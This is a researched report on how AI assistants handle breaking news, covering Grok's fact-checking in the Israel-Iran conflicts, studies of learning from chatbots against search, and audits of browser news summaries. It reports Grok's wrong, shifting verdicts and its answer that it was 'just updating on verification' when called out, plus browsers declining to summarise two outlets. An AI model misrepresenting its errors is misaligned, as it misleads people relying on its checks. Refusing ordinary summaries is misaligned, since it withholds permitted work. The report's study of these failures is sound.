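X made Grok available in replies in March 2025, three months before Israel attacked Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict from 12 to 15 June. Nearly half dealt with misinformation and verification.

One AI-generated video, which 6.8 million people saw, falsely showed Tel Aviv's airport in ruins. Grok answered 312 questions about it. Its answers on whether the video was real sometimes changed within a minute, and some placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage in Tel Aviv. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times in calling the video fake, though some replies still treated the footage as real.

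Answers based on provisional knowledge should change only when the evidence does. No new evidence about the airport video was arriving from one minute to the next, but the replies varied because the system produced each one from scratch using weak evidence. Anyone who asked only once could not see this variation.

In other cases the verdict was consistently wrong. The BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* describes an AI-made video of missile trucks driving out of a mountain, in which rocks moved by themselves. Grok repeatedly called it real and cited Newsweek and Reuters. DFRLab found that Grok also called a fake clip of collapsing buildings real, citing accurate reports from CBS and CNN. Those reports confirmed that Iran had fired missiles at Israel, but not that the clip came from the attack. An assistant that searches for the event instead of the clip will keep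 making this mistake.

Grok could also be cautious. In more than 170 replies about a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, it consistently said it could not verify the story. The person who posted the claim had made it up as an April Fool's joke. NPR reporters tried other chatbots for a story on The Public's Radio website. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said one image was not from the war, but attributed it to the wrong military operation. Claude said it could not tell whether the material was authentic, which was unhelpful but not misleading.

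### Minab

RTÉ found that mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million on the first day of the larger war in February 2026, from a daily average of 1.27 million. On 5 March Elon Musk, who owns X, urged people to fact-check posts with Grok.

By then Grok had already given wrong answers about the school in Minab. Chandra traced three accounts Grok gave of the same genuine video. It first placed the video in Peshawar, Pakistan, after a Taliban attack in 2014. When a user asked for proof, it linked to an old NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the clip. It told other users that the video showed Kabul in 2021. Its later replies correctly placed the video in Minab. When people accused Grok of lying, it answered that it was "just updating on verification".

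That defence confuses a false statement with a provisional one. A provisional answer on the first day would have been that the footage might show Minab and that journalists were still checking. The answers Peshawar and Kabul were wrong from the start, and no evidence ever supported them. Checking was also possible quite early, as Nilo Tabrizy, an investigative reporter, matched the building to a location in Minab on the day of the strike.

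According to EBU Spotlight, people who accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE of publishing a fake relied on Grok's reply about Kabul, and Grok repeated the mistake for hours. A columnist in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) complained that the error kept circulating while the correction never went viral. RTÉ describes a similar episode from August 2025, when Grok misidentified a starving girl in an AFP photograph from Gaza as a Yemeni child photographed in 2018, and people accused a French politician of disinformation for sharing the picture.

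Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, and some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-made. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) explains that later checks showed it was authentic. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026), which draws on the work of the Persian-language fact-checkers Factnameh, found that Grok had placed the graves in Jakarta and given different explanations in other replies. A fake picture of the children's funeral was also circulating, and in Full Fact's trial, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted it as real.

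Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation of fakery only has to create "an interval of doubt", even if checking later disproves it. This doubt helps people with something to hide, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". An AI assistant adds to the doubt when it wrongly says that a genuine photograph is old or from another country, even if it quickly changes its answer.

### What Grok got right, and how fast

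These cases come from journalists and fact-checkers who were looking for mistakes, so they can't show how often Grok is wrong. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* offers some balance, covering a year of Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, up to August 2026. These mentions rose from three on the day before the war to 147 on its first day and 214 on the next, and by the ceasefire of 8 April they had reached 560, in 17 languages. Many of the replies gave accurate answers about Minab or exposed AI-made images, using checks that Factnameh had published hours or days before. Readers who would never have visited a Persian fact-checking site got its findings in their own language. However, replies that cite a fact-checker are likely to be among Grok's better ones.

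*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied a broader sample of verification requests, which users sent to Grok in January and February 2026, mostly before the war. It compared Grok's replies with X's Community Notes. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. When a note appeared, it came a median of 7.3 hours after the first question. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts ever displayed a note, so for most doubtful posts Grok's reply was the only public check. *Asking Grok* (2026) likewise found little overlap between the posts people ask about and those that get notes.

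It is less certain whether Grok's answers in that sample were right. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which an older version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The two rates are close partly because the posts were hard to judge. Fact-checkers can also wait before publishing a verdict on a difficult post, while Grok replies within a minute.

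### What a verdict of "real" is worth

When an assistant says a clip is real, the chance that it is right depends on how often it makes mistakes and on what share of the clips are fake. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of the clips people ask about in a crisis are genuine, and that the assistant labels as real 95% of the genuine clips and 30% of the fakes. About 68% of the clips it labels as real would then be genuine.

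Out of 100 clips, 40 are genuine and the assistant passes 38 of them. It also passes 18 of the 60 fakes. It has said "real" 56 times and been right 38 times, so its "real" is correct about 68% of the time. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known, does the same sum:

P(genuine, given "real") = (0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.38 / 0.56 ≈ 0.68

If an assistant checks 40 genuine clips and 60 fakes, recognising 95% of the genuine clips but also passing 30% of the fakes, nearly a third of the clips it approves are fake. If it passed only 10% of the fakes, 38 of its 44 approvals would be correct, or 86%. If it recognised every genuine clip but still passed 30% of the fakes, only 69% of its approvals would be correct.

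How often a "real" verdict is right depends just as much on the share of clips that are genuine. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok judged 51.4% of posts true when it gave a clear verdict. At the original error rates, a "real" verdict would be right 76% of the time if half the clips were genuine. If only 20% were genuine, it would be right 44% of the time, and people would do better to disbelieve it even though the assistant's error rates had not changed.

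The 30% is close to the 31% of replies that accepted the fake airport video, but DFRLab counted replies to a single clip, while the example uses a share across many clips. The 95% is probably too high, given what happened with Minab. If the assistant recognised only 70% of genuine clips and called the rest fake, 12 of its 54 "fake" verdicts would be about real footage.

Asking again can help a little. Under the original numbers, a clip that got "real" both times would be genuine 87% of the time if the two answers were independent, but they aren't, because both draw on the same search results and captions. A second answer that contradicts the first is probably more useful than one that agrees, since it shows that neither answer is reliable.

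An assistant could also cut the share of fakes it passes as real from 30% to 10% without getting any better at spotting them, by answering "I can't tell" for two thirds of the fakes it now passes. This would probably leave some genuine clips unconfirmed too. If it answered "I can't tell" for half of the genuine clips it now recognises, its "real" verdicts would be right 76% of the time, up from 68%. Grok seldom held back in Wack and Warren's sample, giving a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts it answered and declining to judge 2.1%.

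## What people learn from assistants compared with search and reading

Audits score only what assistants write, so researchers measure learning by questioning people before and after they use a chatbot, a search engine or an article, and comparing the changes.

### Four things a reader can gain

Someone who reads about an event can learn true things about it, reject false claims, understand why it happened, and feel informed. People often achieve some of these outcomes without the others. Suppose regulators close a regional bank on a Friday and promise that savers will get up to €100,000 back on Monday. The bank failed because it had put its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Large customers noticed and withdrew their money. An online rumour blames hackers.

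Ana reads a three-line summary. She knows the date and the limit but believes the rumour about hackers, which the summary didn't mention. Ben works in bank security and knows the rumour is false, but he doesn't know when savers will get their money. Carla reads a long article. She can explain the bonds and see that another bank with similar bonds may be next, but she feels she barely understands the subject. Dev watches short clips all evening and feels he has the whole picture, but he would do worst of the four on a quiz.

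Good tests of what people learn include false statements as well as true ones, because otherwise someone who agrees with everything would get full marks. They also distinguish not knowing an answer from believing a wrong one. *KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tests what people learn from science news and includes an "I do not know" option on every question. This separates readers who filled a gap in their knowledge from those who corrected a false belief.

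### Political knowledge in Britain and the United States

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, is the most direct test of chatbots against search engines. It began with a survey of 2,499 UK adults in the days after the July 2024 general election. Among people who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs, or about 13% of eligible voters. The question covered any British current affairs over the previous four weeks, so 13% is probably too high for election information alone. Asked separately where they got political information, 9% of people named chatbots. Of those who had used chatbots for politics, 89% called them useful and 87% called them accurate, which is evidence of how informed they felt.

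The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, of whom 1,147 took part in the comparison with search. Participants rated their agreement with 16 statements, half of them true, on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and then rated all the statements again.

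Researching with a chatbot or search engine made people agree more with true statements and less with false ones. The combined effect was very roughly 0.4 of a point on a seven-point scale, compared with an average preference for true statements over false ones of about one point. On the statistical model's scale, these figures were 0.26 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32) and 0.67. The gains from chatbots and search differed by only 0.02 on the model's scale (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner on average (17.9 minutes against 19.8).

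Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search work equally well, which slightly overstates their results. They had decided that a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction was too small to matter. Researchers usually call two methods equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference falls within such a range, and theirs extends beyond it on both sides. The true difference could favour search by about a third of the average gain, or chatbots by about half of it. Chatbots clearly taught people something, and there is no sign that they taught less than search, but the trial can't rule out a moderate gap.

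The other 1,711 participants all used GPT-4o. Some used a version instructed to support whatever they already believed, and others used one that argued for a randomly chosen side. Both groups' beliefs improved about as much as those of people who used the ordinary version. The UK AI Security Institute's own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, says fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated", but notes that the trials covered one country, a few models and short sessions.

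American results are similar. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two nationally representative experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, in which people used ChatGPT, Google Search or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help. They learned about as much as Google users and were about as confident in what they had learned, but they understood what they had researched better.

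### Shallower knowledge

Other researchers have found that people gain shallower knowledge from chatbots than from web search. In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants learned about a practical subject, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from a chatbot's summary or from ordinary web links, and then wrote advice on it. The researchers judged depth of knowledge from participants' own reports, human judges and software that analysed the text, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found chatbot users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

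Melumad and Yun think people learn by finding sources and fitting them together, and that a ready-made summary spares them this work. They also tested other explanations. Melumad writes that the gap in learning remained when both groups saw the same facts, and when both used Google but one read its AI Overview and the other its links. Adding links to ChatGPT's answers didn't close the gap either, and only about one in four of the roughly 800 people in that experiment clicked any.

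Thin, generic advice can be entirely true, so depth in this sense is different from accuracy. PsyPost points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to try hard. Summaries make it easy to put in little effort, so the gap may be smaller among people who care about the answer, although the results did hold for topics that mattered to participants personally. The topics were also mostly practical know-how, which differs from knowing why a government fell.

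These findings and Taylor and Richey's can both be true. A chatbot's explanation may be easier to follow than a page of search results, so people do well on questions about it. But writing something useful for another person requires details and examples, and people who search for themselves come across more of those. Someone who relies on an assistant may therefore be able to follow a news story but have little to add when friends discuss it.

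People can also learn less when a summary replaces a text they could have read themselves. In *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, Etkin, Etkin and colleagues had 195 Americans aged 18 to 22 read five passages from a college entrance test, one unaided and each of the others with a different tool built on GPT-4. One tool showed a summary instead of the passage. Participants answered ten questions from memory after each passage, and the researchers grouped them into weaker and stronger readers by their unaided score. Weaker readers scored higher with the summary than they had unaided (Cohen's d = 0.45), while stronger readers scored lower, with a large effect (d = 0.83).

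Part of that pattern would appear even if the tools did nothing. With only ten questions, a good reader can do badly on one passage by chance, land in the weaker group and then score higher on the next passage, while a lucky guesser can do the opposite. This effect, called regression to the mean, could help explain why all four tools seemed to help the weaker group and hurt the stronger one.

It can't explain the differences between the tools, though, and the summary came last in both groups. Stronger readers lost 0.83 with the summary but only 0.33 with a chatbot that asked them questions about the full passage. Weaker readers gained 0.86 with that chatbot, nearly twice what they gained from the summary. So people probably understand more when they keep the text and get help with it. An experiment described in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, fits this. Students who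 got AI-written summaries or mind maps while learning from a video scored better on an immediate test than students who got neither.

### Feeling informed

People can become more confident without learning more. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people in the United States and India discussed political issues with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 and worked from a fixed set of news articles. It acted as a tutor and was not supposed to give the answers to the quiz that people took before and after. It wrote about seven times as many words as they did.

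People gained more confidence when explanation made up more of the chatbot's text, but they did not gain more on the quiz. Furniturewala and colleagues argue that explanations affect knowledge only through the mental effort people put into the conversation, but the statistic they report for that route is negative, so richer explanations went with slightly smaller knowledge gains in their data. Longer conversations went with larger gains among people who already felt able to understand politics, but had no clear link to gains among people who didn't. These are all correlations, because nobody varied the explanations at random. If they hold up more widely, assistants will do most for people who already feel able to understand the news.

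Jaidka and Furniturewala raise a similar worry about gender in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*. They ran the same kind of tutor with 922 people in the two countries and conclude that searching through a chatbot can widen the gap between men and women in political knowledge. This finding should be tested on a larger and more typical sample, since women made up between 28% and 44% of each of the four groups, and about 95% of the Indian participants had a master's degree or a doctorate.

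The researchers also looked at the articles a chatbot works from. They compared Google News with a search system that imitated ChatGPT's, since ChatGPT's own web search wasn't open to automated testing. Both returned fewer relevant articles about low-income countries, and neither found much relevant material on Panama or Singapore. A chatbot can't teach people much about a subject if the articles it finds are about something else, however well it explains them.

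Confidence does most harm when a person should have said "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that people without AI said "I don't know" 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With AI, they said "I don't know" 3% of the time and were right 9% of the time. If these percentages are shares of all questions, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%.

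People's confidence still nearly doubled, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested, as an AI search summary does. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the AI less and held back from answering more often, though far less often than people without AI. The experiments don't measure how often assistants are wrong, because the researchers deliberately had the AI give wrong answers. They suggest that people seldom notice when an assistant misinforms them.

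The opposite can happen with an ordinary web search. In *Consulting Dr. Google*, a pair of experiments on mental health information, people who searched for social phobia learned new facts about it but felt no better prepared to make decisions about their health. These searchers resemble Carla, while the people in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments resemble Dev. Asking people whether a chatbot kept them well informed will therefore overstate how well chatbots inform them.

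### Whether checking with AI weakens people's own judgement

In an early experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023, *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking*) showed people political headlines with a language model's verdicts on whether they were true. The model was fairly good at spotting false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones overall. When the model wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed that headline less.

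Conversations with assistants seem to help people more than bare verdicts do. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items on their own. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Its task was easier because the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that it got wrong.

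MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that people's unaided judgements immediately after using a chatbot were 15.3 points less accurate by the fourth week than in the first session. The whole drop came from judgements of fake items. The paper concludes that regular use may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation on their own.

The evidence that using the chatbot weakened people's own ability to spot fakes is thin. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the drop could be due to chance. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no group to show how accuracy would have changed without it. Participants may also have grown bored or, as Rani and colleagues mention, tired. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that people didn't get better at spotting fakes. In *Can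 dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, an earlier study of 80 people, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had found the same. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot and returned to 60% on new items without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. Those who used AI for about ten minutes and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The blogger Health Nerd (2026) argues in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?* that the data give little reason to worry about occasional use. That seems fair, since a slump just after losing a tool may be gone by the next day. There is also some counter-evidence from education research. *The calculator analogy*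 describes four large reviews from 2025 that link the use of language models to moderate or large gains in achievement. But these gains may not carry over to news readers, who don't have teachers and exams to make them do the work.

### What the assistant replaces

Whether an assistant helps or harms people's understanding of the news depends on what researchers compare it with. Suppose people take a ten-question quiz on a new pension law. On average, they get two questions right if they have seen no news about it, five after asking an assistant, five after a web search, and seven after reading two full articles. One team could correctly report that assistants more than double quiz scores compared with seeing no news, another that they make no difference compared with search, and a third that they lower scores by two points compared with reading the articles.

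The real experiments follow roughly this order. Chatbots did better than no help in Taylor and Richey's experiments. On factual knowledge, they did about as well as search, both there and in the British trial. The summary did badly in Etkin and colleagues' study, where it replaced the full text. None of these experiments compared assistants with social media, where many people would otherwise get the news. Assistants may easily do better than social media. When Soós and colleagues had 30 science and engineering students read about research findings, a typical student scored under 20% beforehand and about 80% after a news article. Students learned much less from posts on X about the same research.

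The right comparison also depends on what a person would have done without the assistant. If a voter asks a chatbot about immigration figures instead of searching for them, the relevant difference in the British trial is 0.02, so the choice hardly matters. If she would never have looked them up, the relevant difference is closer to 0.26, the whole benefit of doing some research. A subscriber who stops reading his newspaper because the assistant's summary is quicker has made the substitution that had the worst results in Etkin and colleagues' study. Such substitutions could be common, because chatbot users tend to be keen news readers, though many of them keep reading as before.

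Search is becoming a less useful benchmark because, as Luettgau and colleagues point out, most search engines now show AI-written summaries. A researcher who repeated the British trial today would partly be comparing one AI system with another.

### An event an hour old

The political trials covered settled matters. In the British one, the true statements came from think-tank reports, and the chatbots answered from their training because they had no web search. That wouldn't work for an event like the port explosion, where an assistant has only a few early reports to use.

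What people learn then depends on how often the assistant is right and how readily they follow it. In the four-week study, Rani and colleagues found that people who had started with a wrong judgement changed it 81% of the time after talking to the chatbot. Suppose that people judge 60% of claims correctly by themselves, and that they switch to the assistant's verdict 81% of the time when it differs from theirs, whether or not it is right. Marcoccia and colleagues' results make that last assumption plausible. If people and the assistant make their mistakes independently, and the assistant is right on a share *a* of claims, then people end up right on this share:

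0.60 × *a* + 0.40 × *a* × 0.81 + 0.60 × (1 − *a*) × 0.19

People's accuracy with an assistant combines the claims both got right, those where the assistant corrected a person's mistake, and those where the person resisted a wrong verdict. An assistant that is right 95% of the time raises people's accuracy from 60% to 88%. One that is right 60% of the time leaves it unchanged, and one that is right 45% of the time lowers it to 48%. Both the gain and the loss come from people's habit of following the assistant. A trial on settled issues, where assistants are mostly right, will therefore find a gain.

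People can also go on reasoning from an early false claim after it has been corrected, and Rani and colleagues review research on this "continued influence effect". Someone who read at 10:00 that a drone hit the port may still be suspicious of foreign governments on Wednesday, even if she accepts that welding started the fire. The British trial tested people's beliefs only once, right after they did their research, so it couldn't detect this effect.

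Quizzes are also hard to score when the facts are not yet known. At 10:00 nobody knew what had caused the explosion, so even the best-informed person in the city would have answered "I do not know", and most quizzes would mark that wrong. Soós and colleagues record "I do not know" separately but still count it as incorrect when they calculate accuracy.

A trial suited to breaking news would question people after one hour, after six hours and the next day. It would mark each answer against what the evidence supported at the time, and check whether people still believed the first version of the story. Researchers can't know when news will break, but they could keep a panel of volunteers on call and write the questions as the reports came in. Suzgun and colleagues have already shown that a language model can turn a day's news into a quiz within hours.

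## What summaries leave out

People who read a summary in place of an article can learn only what the summary kept. Some of the story has to go, and the loss can matter even when every remaining sentence is true. Flattening is the loss of detail, qualification, emotion or disagreement when a person or a program condenses an account. Here is an invented news report:

"The health ministry on Monday proposed closing the maternity ward at Eastham hospital and sending women in labour to the city, 50 kilometres away. The ministry says the ward delivers too few babies to be safe. Ines Moreau, who ran the ward until March, says the ministry counted only six months of births. About 400 people protested outside the hospital on Tuesday. Residents raised money for the ward last year after the ministry promised to keep it open, and many said they felt cheated."

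One summary might read: "The health ministry has proposed closing Eastham's maternity ward, saying the ward delivers too few babies to be safe. The ward's former head disputes the ministry's figures. Residents are angry because they raised money for the ward after the ministry promised to keep it open."

Another summary of the same length might read: "The health ministry plans to close the maternity ward at Eastham hospital and send women in labour to the city 50 kilometres away. It says the ward delivers too few babies to be safe. About 400 people protested outside the hospital on Tuesday."

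Both are true. But a reader of the second would probably take the closure as settled and the protest as the usual reluctance to lose a local service, so she would see no point in writing to the ministry before it decides.

Flattening differs from both error and simplification. The second summary would contain an error if it said "will close" instead of "plans to close", because the ministry hasn't decided yet. Simplification puts the same claim in easier words, as "too few babies to be safe" presumably does for a table of births per midwife.

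A calm summary is easy to mistake for a neutral one. A neutral summary takes no side, but it can contain a great deal of anger as long as readers can tell whose anger it is. The first summary reports the anger and makes clear whose it is. The second is calmer but less neutral, because it leaves out every argument except the ministry's.

### Three browsers and 13,777 articles

Browser summaries are a good place to look for flattening because each one condenses a single page. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) sampled 15,000 political articles from 15 US outlets, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and asked the browser's own assistant for a summary. After the team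 removed failed attempts, videos and very short items, 13,777 articles had summaries from all three browsers, for a total of 41,331 summaries. The team left out two sites further to the right, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise them.

GPT-5.5 then checked each summary against its article, sentence by sentence. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% were unverifiable, meaning the article neither confirmed nor contradicted them. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, and Chrome had the lowest, at 76.6%.

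Unverifiable sentences are often harmless. When a member of the team read 880 sentences from 90 summaries, only nine contained a made-up claim, each in a different summary. Some of the others added accurate background, such as the fact that two stock indices are Indian. The most common fault was loose attribution, in which "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". This makes two people who may have disagreed sound as if they agreed.

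This kind of check can't detect what a summary leaves out. The second Eastham summary would score 100%, since the article supports every sentence in it. The broadcasters' journalists might have marked it down, because they also rated missing context.

### What happened to the tone

Xia and colleagues also rated the tone and political slant of every article and summary. The first column below comes from the raw counts in their appendix.

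| | Articles that had it | Toned down in the summary | Added where the article had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 59.5% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 49.1% | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Ideological slant | 39.2% | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Fear | 77.6% | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Anger appeared in 59.5% of the articles, compared with 41% of summaries from the Comet browser, 33% of Chrome's and 20% of Edge's. Strong anger appeared in 791 articles but only 37 of Edge's summaries. Comet toned down about a fifth of the politically slanted articles but added slant to enough neutral ones to cancel most of the effect, so 37% of its summaries leaned left or right.

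Summaries were sometimes more frightening than the articles. The researchers read 70 articles that were not fearful but whose three summaries all were. Usually the summaries had left out a qualification. An MSNBC article spent 20 paragraphs on whether Americans would get the promised "DOGE dividend checks", while its summaries opened by saying the payments were almost certainly not coming. Another article began with firefighters bringing a blaze under control, but its summaries began with the fire breaking out.

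### Praise goes, criticism stays

Articles favourable to Republicans were more likely to get a more neutral summary than articles critical of them (41.2% of 835 articles, compared with 22.6% of 4,203). For Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% for favourable articles and 33.3% for critical ones.

Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles alongside their summaries and found two likely reasons. Favourable coverage tends to come from upbeat wording and one-sided quotation, which summarising removes, whereas criticism is usually the substance of the article. Criticism of Democrats was also often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans, which made it easier to drop, while criticism of Republicans more often filled the whole article. Their labels fit this second reason, since 27% of the articles critical of Democrats also favoured Republicans, while only 14% of those critical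 of Republicans favoured Democrats. Together, these reasons could explain why the gap appeared for only one party, though 20 articles is a small sample.

Edge neutralised 53% of the articles favourable to Republicans, compared with 40% for Chrome and 31% for Comet, and the difference isn't fully explained. Edge usually opens by calling its summary "clear" and "concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may be biased here.

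In the raw counts, about five articles were critical of Republicans for every one that favoured them. The ratio was still about five to one in Comet's and Chrome's summaries, but seven to one in Edge's. The same ratio for Democrats fell slightly in all three, from 2.8 in the articles to between 2.3 and 2.6 in the summaries. Someone who read the news only through Edge would therefore see coverage noticeably harsher on Republicans than the press's own, while the other two browsers would change the picture only a little.

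The direction of such a lean may change. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, found that several older models' summaries of 20,344 articles leaned towards the Democrats, most strongly on gun control. In the browser audit, summaries moved to the right on guns, among other topics.

### How a model rates anger

GPT-5.2 did most of the rating in the browser audit. It placed each text on a five-point scale from far left to far right, and rated anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. A separate classifier, trained on news outlets' Facebook posts, rated negativity. An article counted as toned down if its summary got a milder rating than it did.

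Two people labelled 25 articles and their 75 summaries by hand to test the ratings. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 80% of the time on slant and 80% on anger. Most texts are centrist, so a rater who called everything centrist would have matched GPT-5.2's own labels about two thirds of the time across the full set. On the stricter F1 score, which gives rare categories such as strong anger as much weight as common ones, GPT-5.2 scored 0.47 for slant and 0.53 for anger, where 1 is perfect. But its slant errors were mostly a single step on the scale, and the two people agreed with each other on slant only 79% of the time.

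Language models may also call texts centrist too readily. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, gave nine models 12,000 articles, split evenly between left, centre and right. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the reference label 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. All the commercial models, including GPT-5, overused the centre label. A short summary offers fewer clues than a full article, so a model with this habit might rate it as centrist because it shows too little evidence of a slant. Part of the measured drop in slant could therefore come from the rating rather than the summary. The rest is probably real, since models also drift to the centre when they write. When Kennedy and colleagues asked for summaries with a left or right slant, most of those that missed the requested slant were rated centrist, although the judge was another model,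 Gemini 3 Pro.

Models are weakest at the interpretive reading needed to keep a summary from flattening a story. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) found that they trailed human coders on every task in a study of news coverage. They handled simple labels but were inadequate for more complex frames that require interpretation.

The biggest gap in the browser audit is its definition of anger. For slant, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore the views of people the author merely quotes, but their instruction for anger covers any "expressions of frustration, irritation, or rage", with no such exception. A columnist's sneer and a mother's fury at the men who killed her son therefore count alike, and removing either counts as toning the article down. We can't tell from the 56.1% figure how often a summary dropped a journalist's own anger and how often it dropped the reason people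 were angry.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, seem at first to contradict the audit. They studied framing, which they define as presenting an event through a particular interpretation, by choice of words or by what a writer emphasises and omits. In one example, a human summary reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary left out the names of the three animals and added a scandal, describing the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals".

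Of 27 systems tested, the larger ones, such as GPT-4, framed the news more often than human summarisers did. In political news, people framed about 53% of their summaries, and nearly all the larger models did so more often. Xia and colleagues compared a summary with the full article, which has more room for slant, while Pastorino and Moosavi compared it with one sentence by a human writer. So a browser summary could be milder than its article and still more loaded than a careful editor's version. The 27 systems are also old, and a jury of three models did most of the labelling. When experts checked a sample, they found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had labelled unframed.

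### Claims that grow

A summary that drops a qualification can broaden a claim as well as simplify it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific papers and abstracts they were based on. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about particular patients into statements about patients in general, past-tense results into present-tense ones, or descriptions into advice.

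One original text reported that dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. It left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B made broader claims than the originals in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the chatbots' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries for a medical journal's digest. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with simply asking for a summary. Claude's summaries, by contrast, didn't differ significantly from the originals.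 The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold today. The test was also strict, because a change of tense alone, which is routine in journalism, could count as a broader claim.

The same thing can happen to a news report. "Most of the 800 renters we surveyed in two cities opposed the budget" becomes "Renters oppose the budget", which makes a survey result sound like a position shared by renters in general. Hedges are easy to lose as well. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which studied transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summarising tended to remove the speakers' conversational hedges and added a smaller number of formal ones.

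Summaries may also leave out dissenters. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 people's opinions on a question. Every model's summaries represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that summaries of a debate may omit speakers because of when they speak, regardless of what they say. News reports usually put the official announcement first and the objection further down, so a summary could underrepresent somebody like Ines Moreau both because she dissents and because her objection appears late.

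### Whether less anger is better

The main argument for a calmer summary is that people who avoid grim news might read it. In *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026), Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues gave 180 Americans an article about disaster planning rewritten by a language model, and gave another 45 the original. Extreme wording raised readers' average anger from 2.93 to 3.51 on a five-point scale and their disgust from 2.62 to 3.36, but hardly changed their trust in the article. The study used only one article and tested the effect of adding emotion. Removing emotion may not have an equal and opposite effect.

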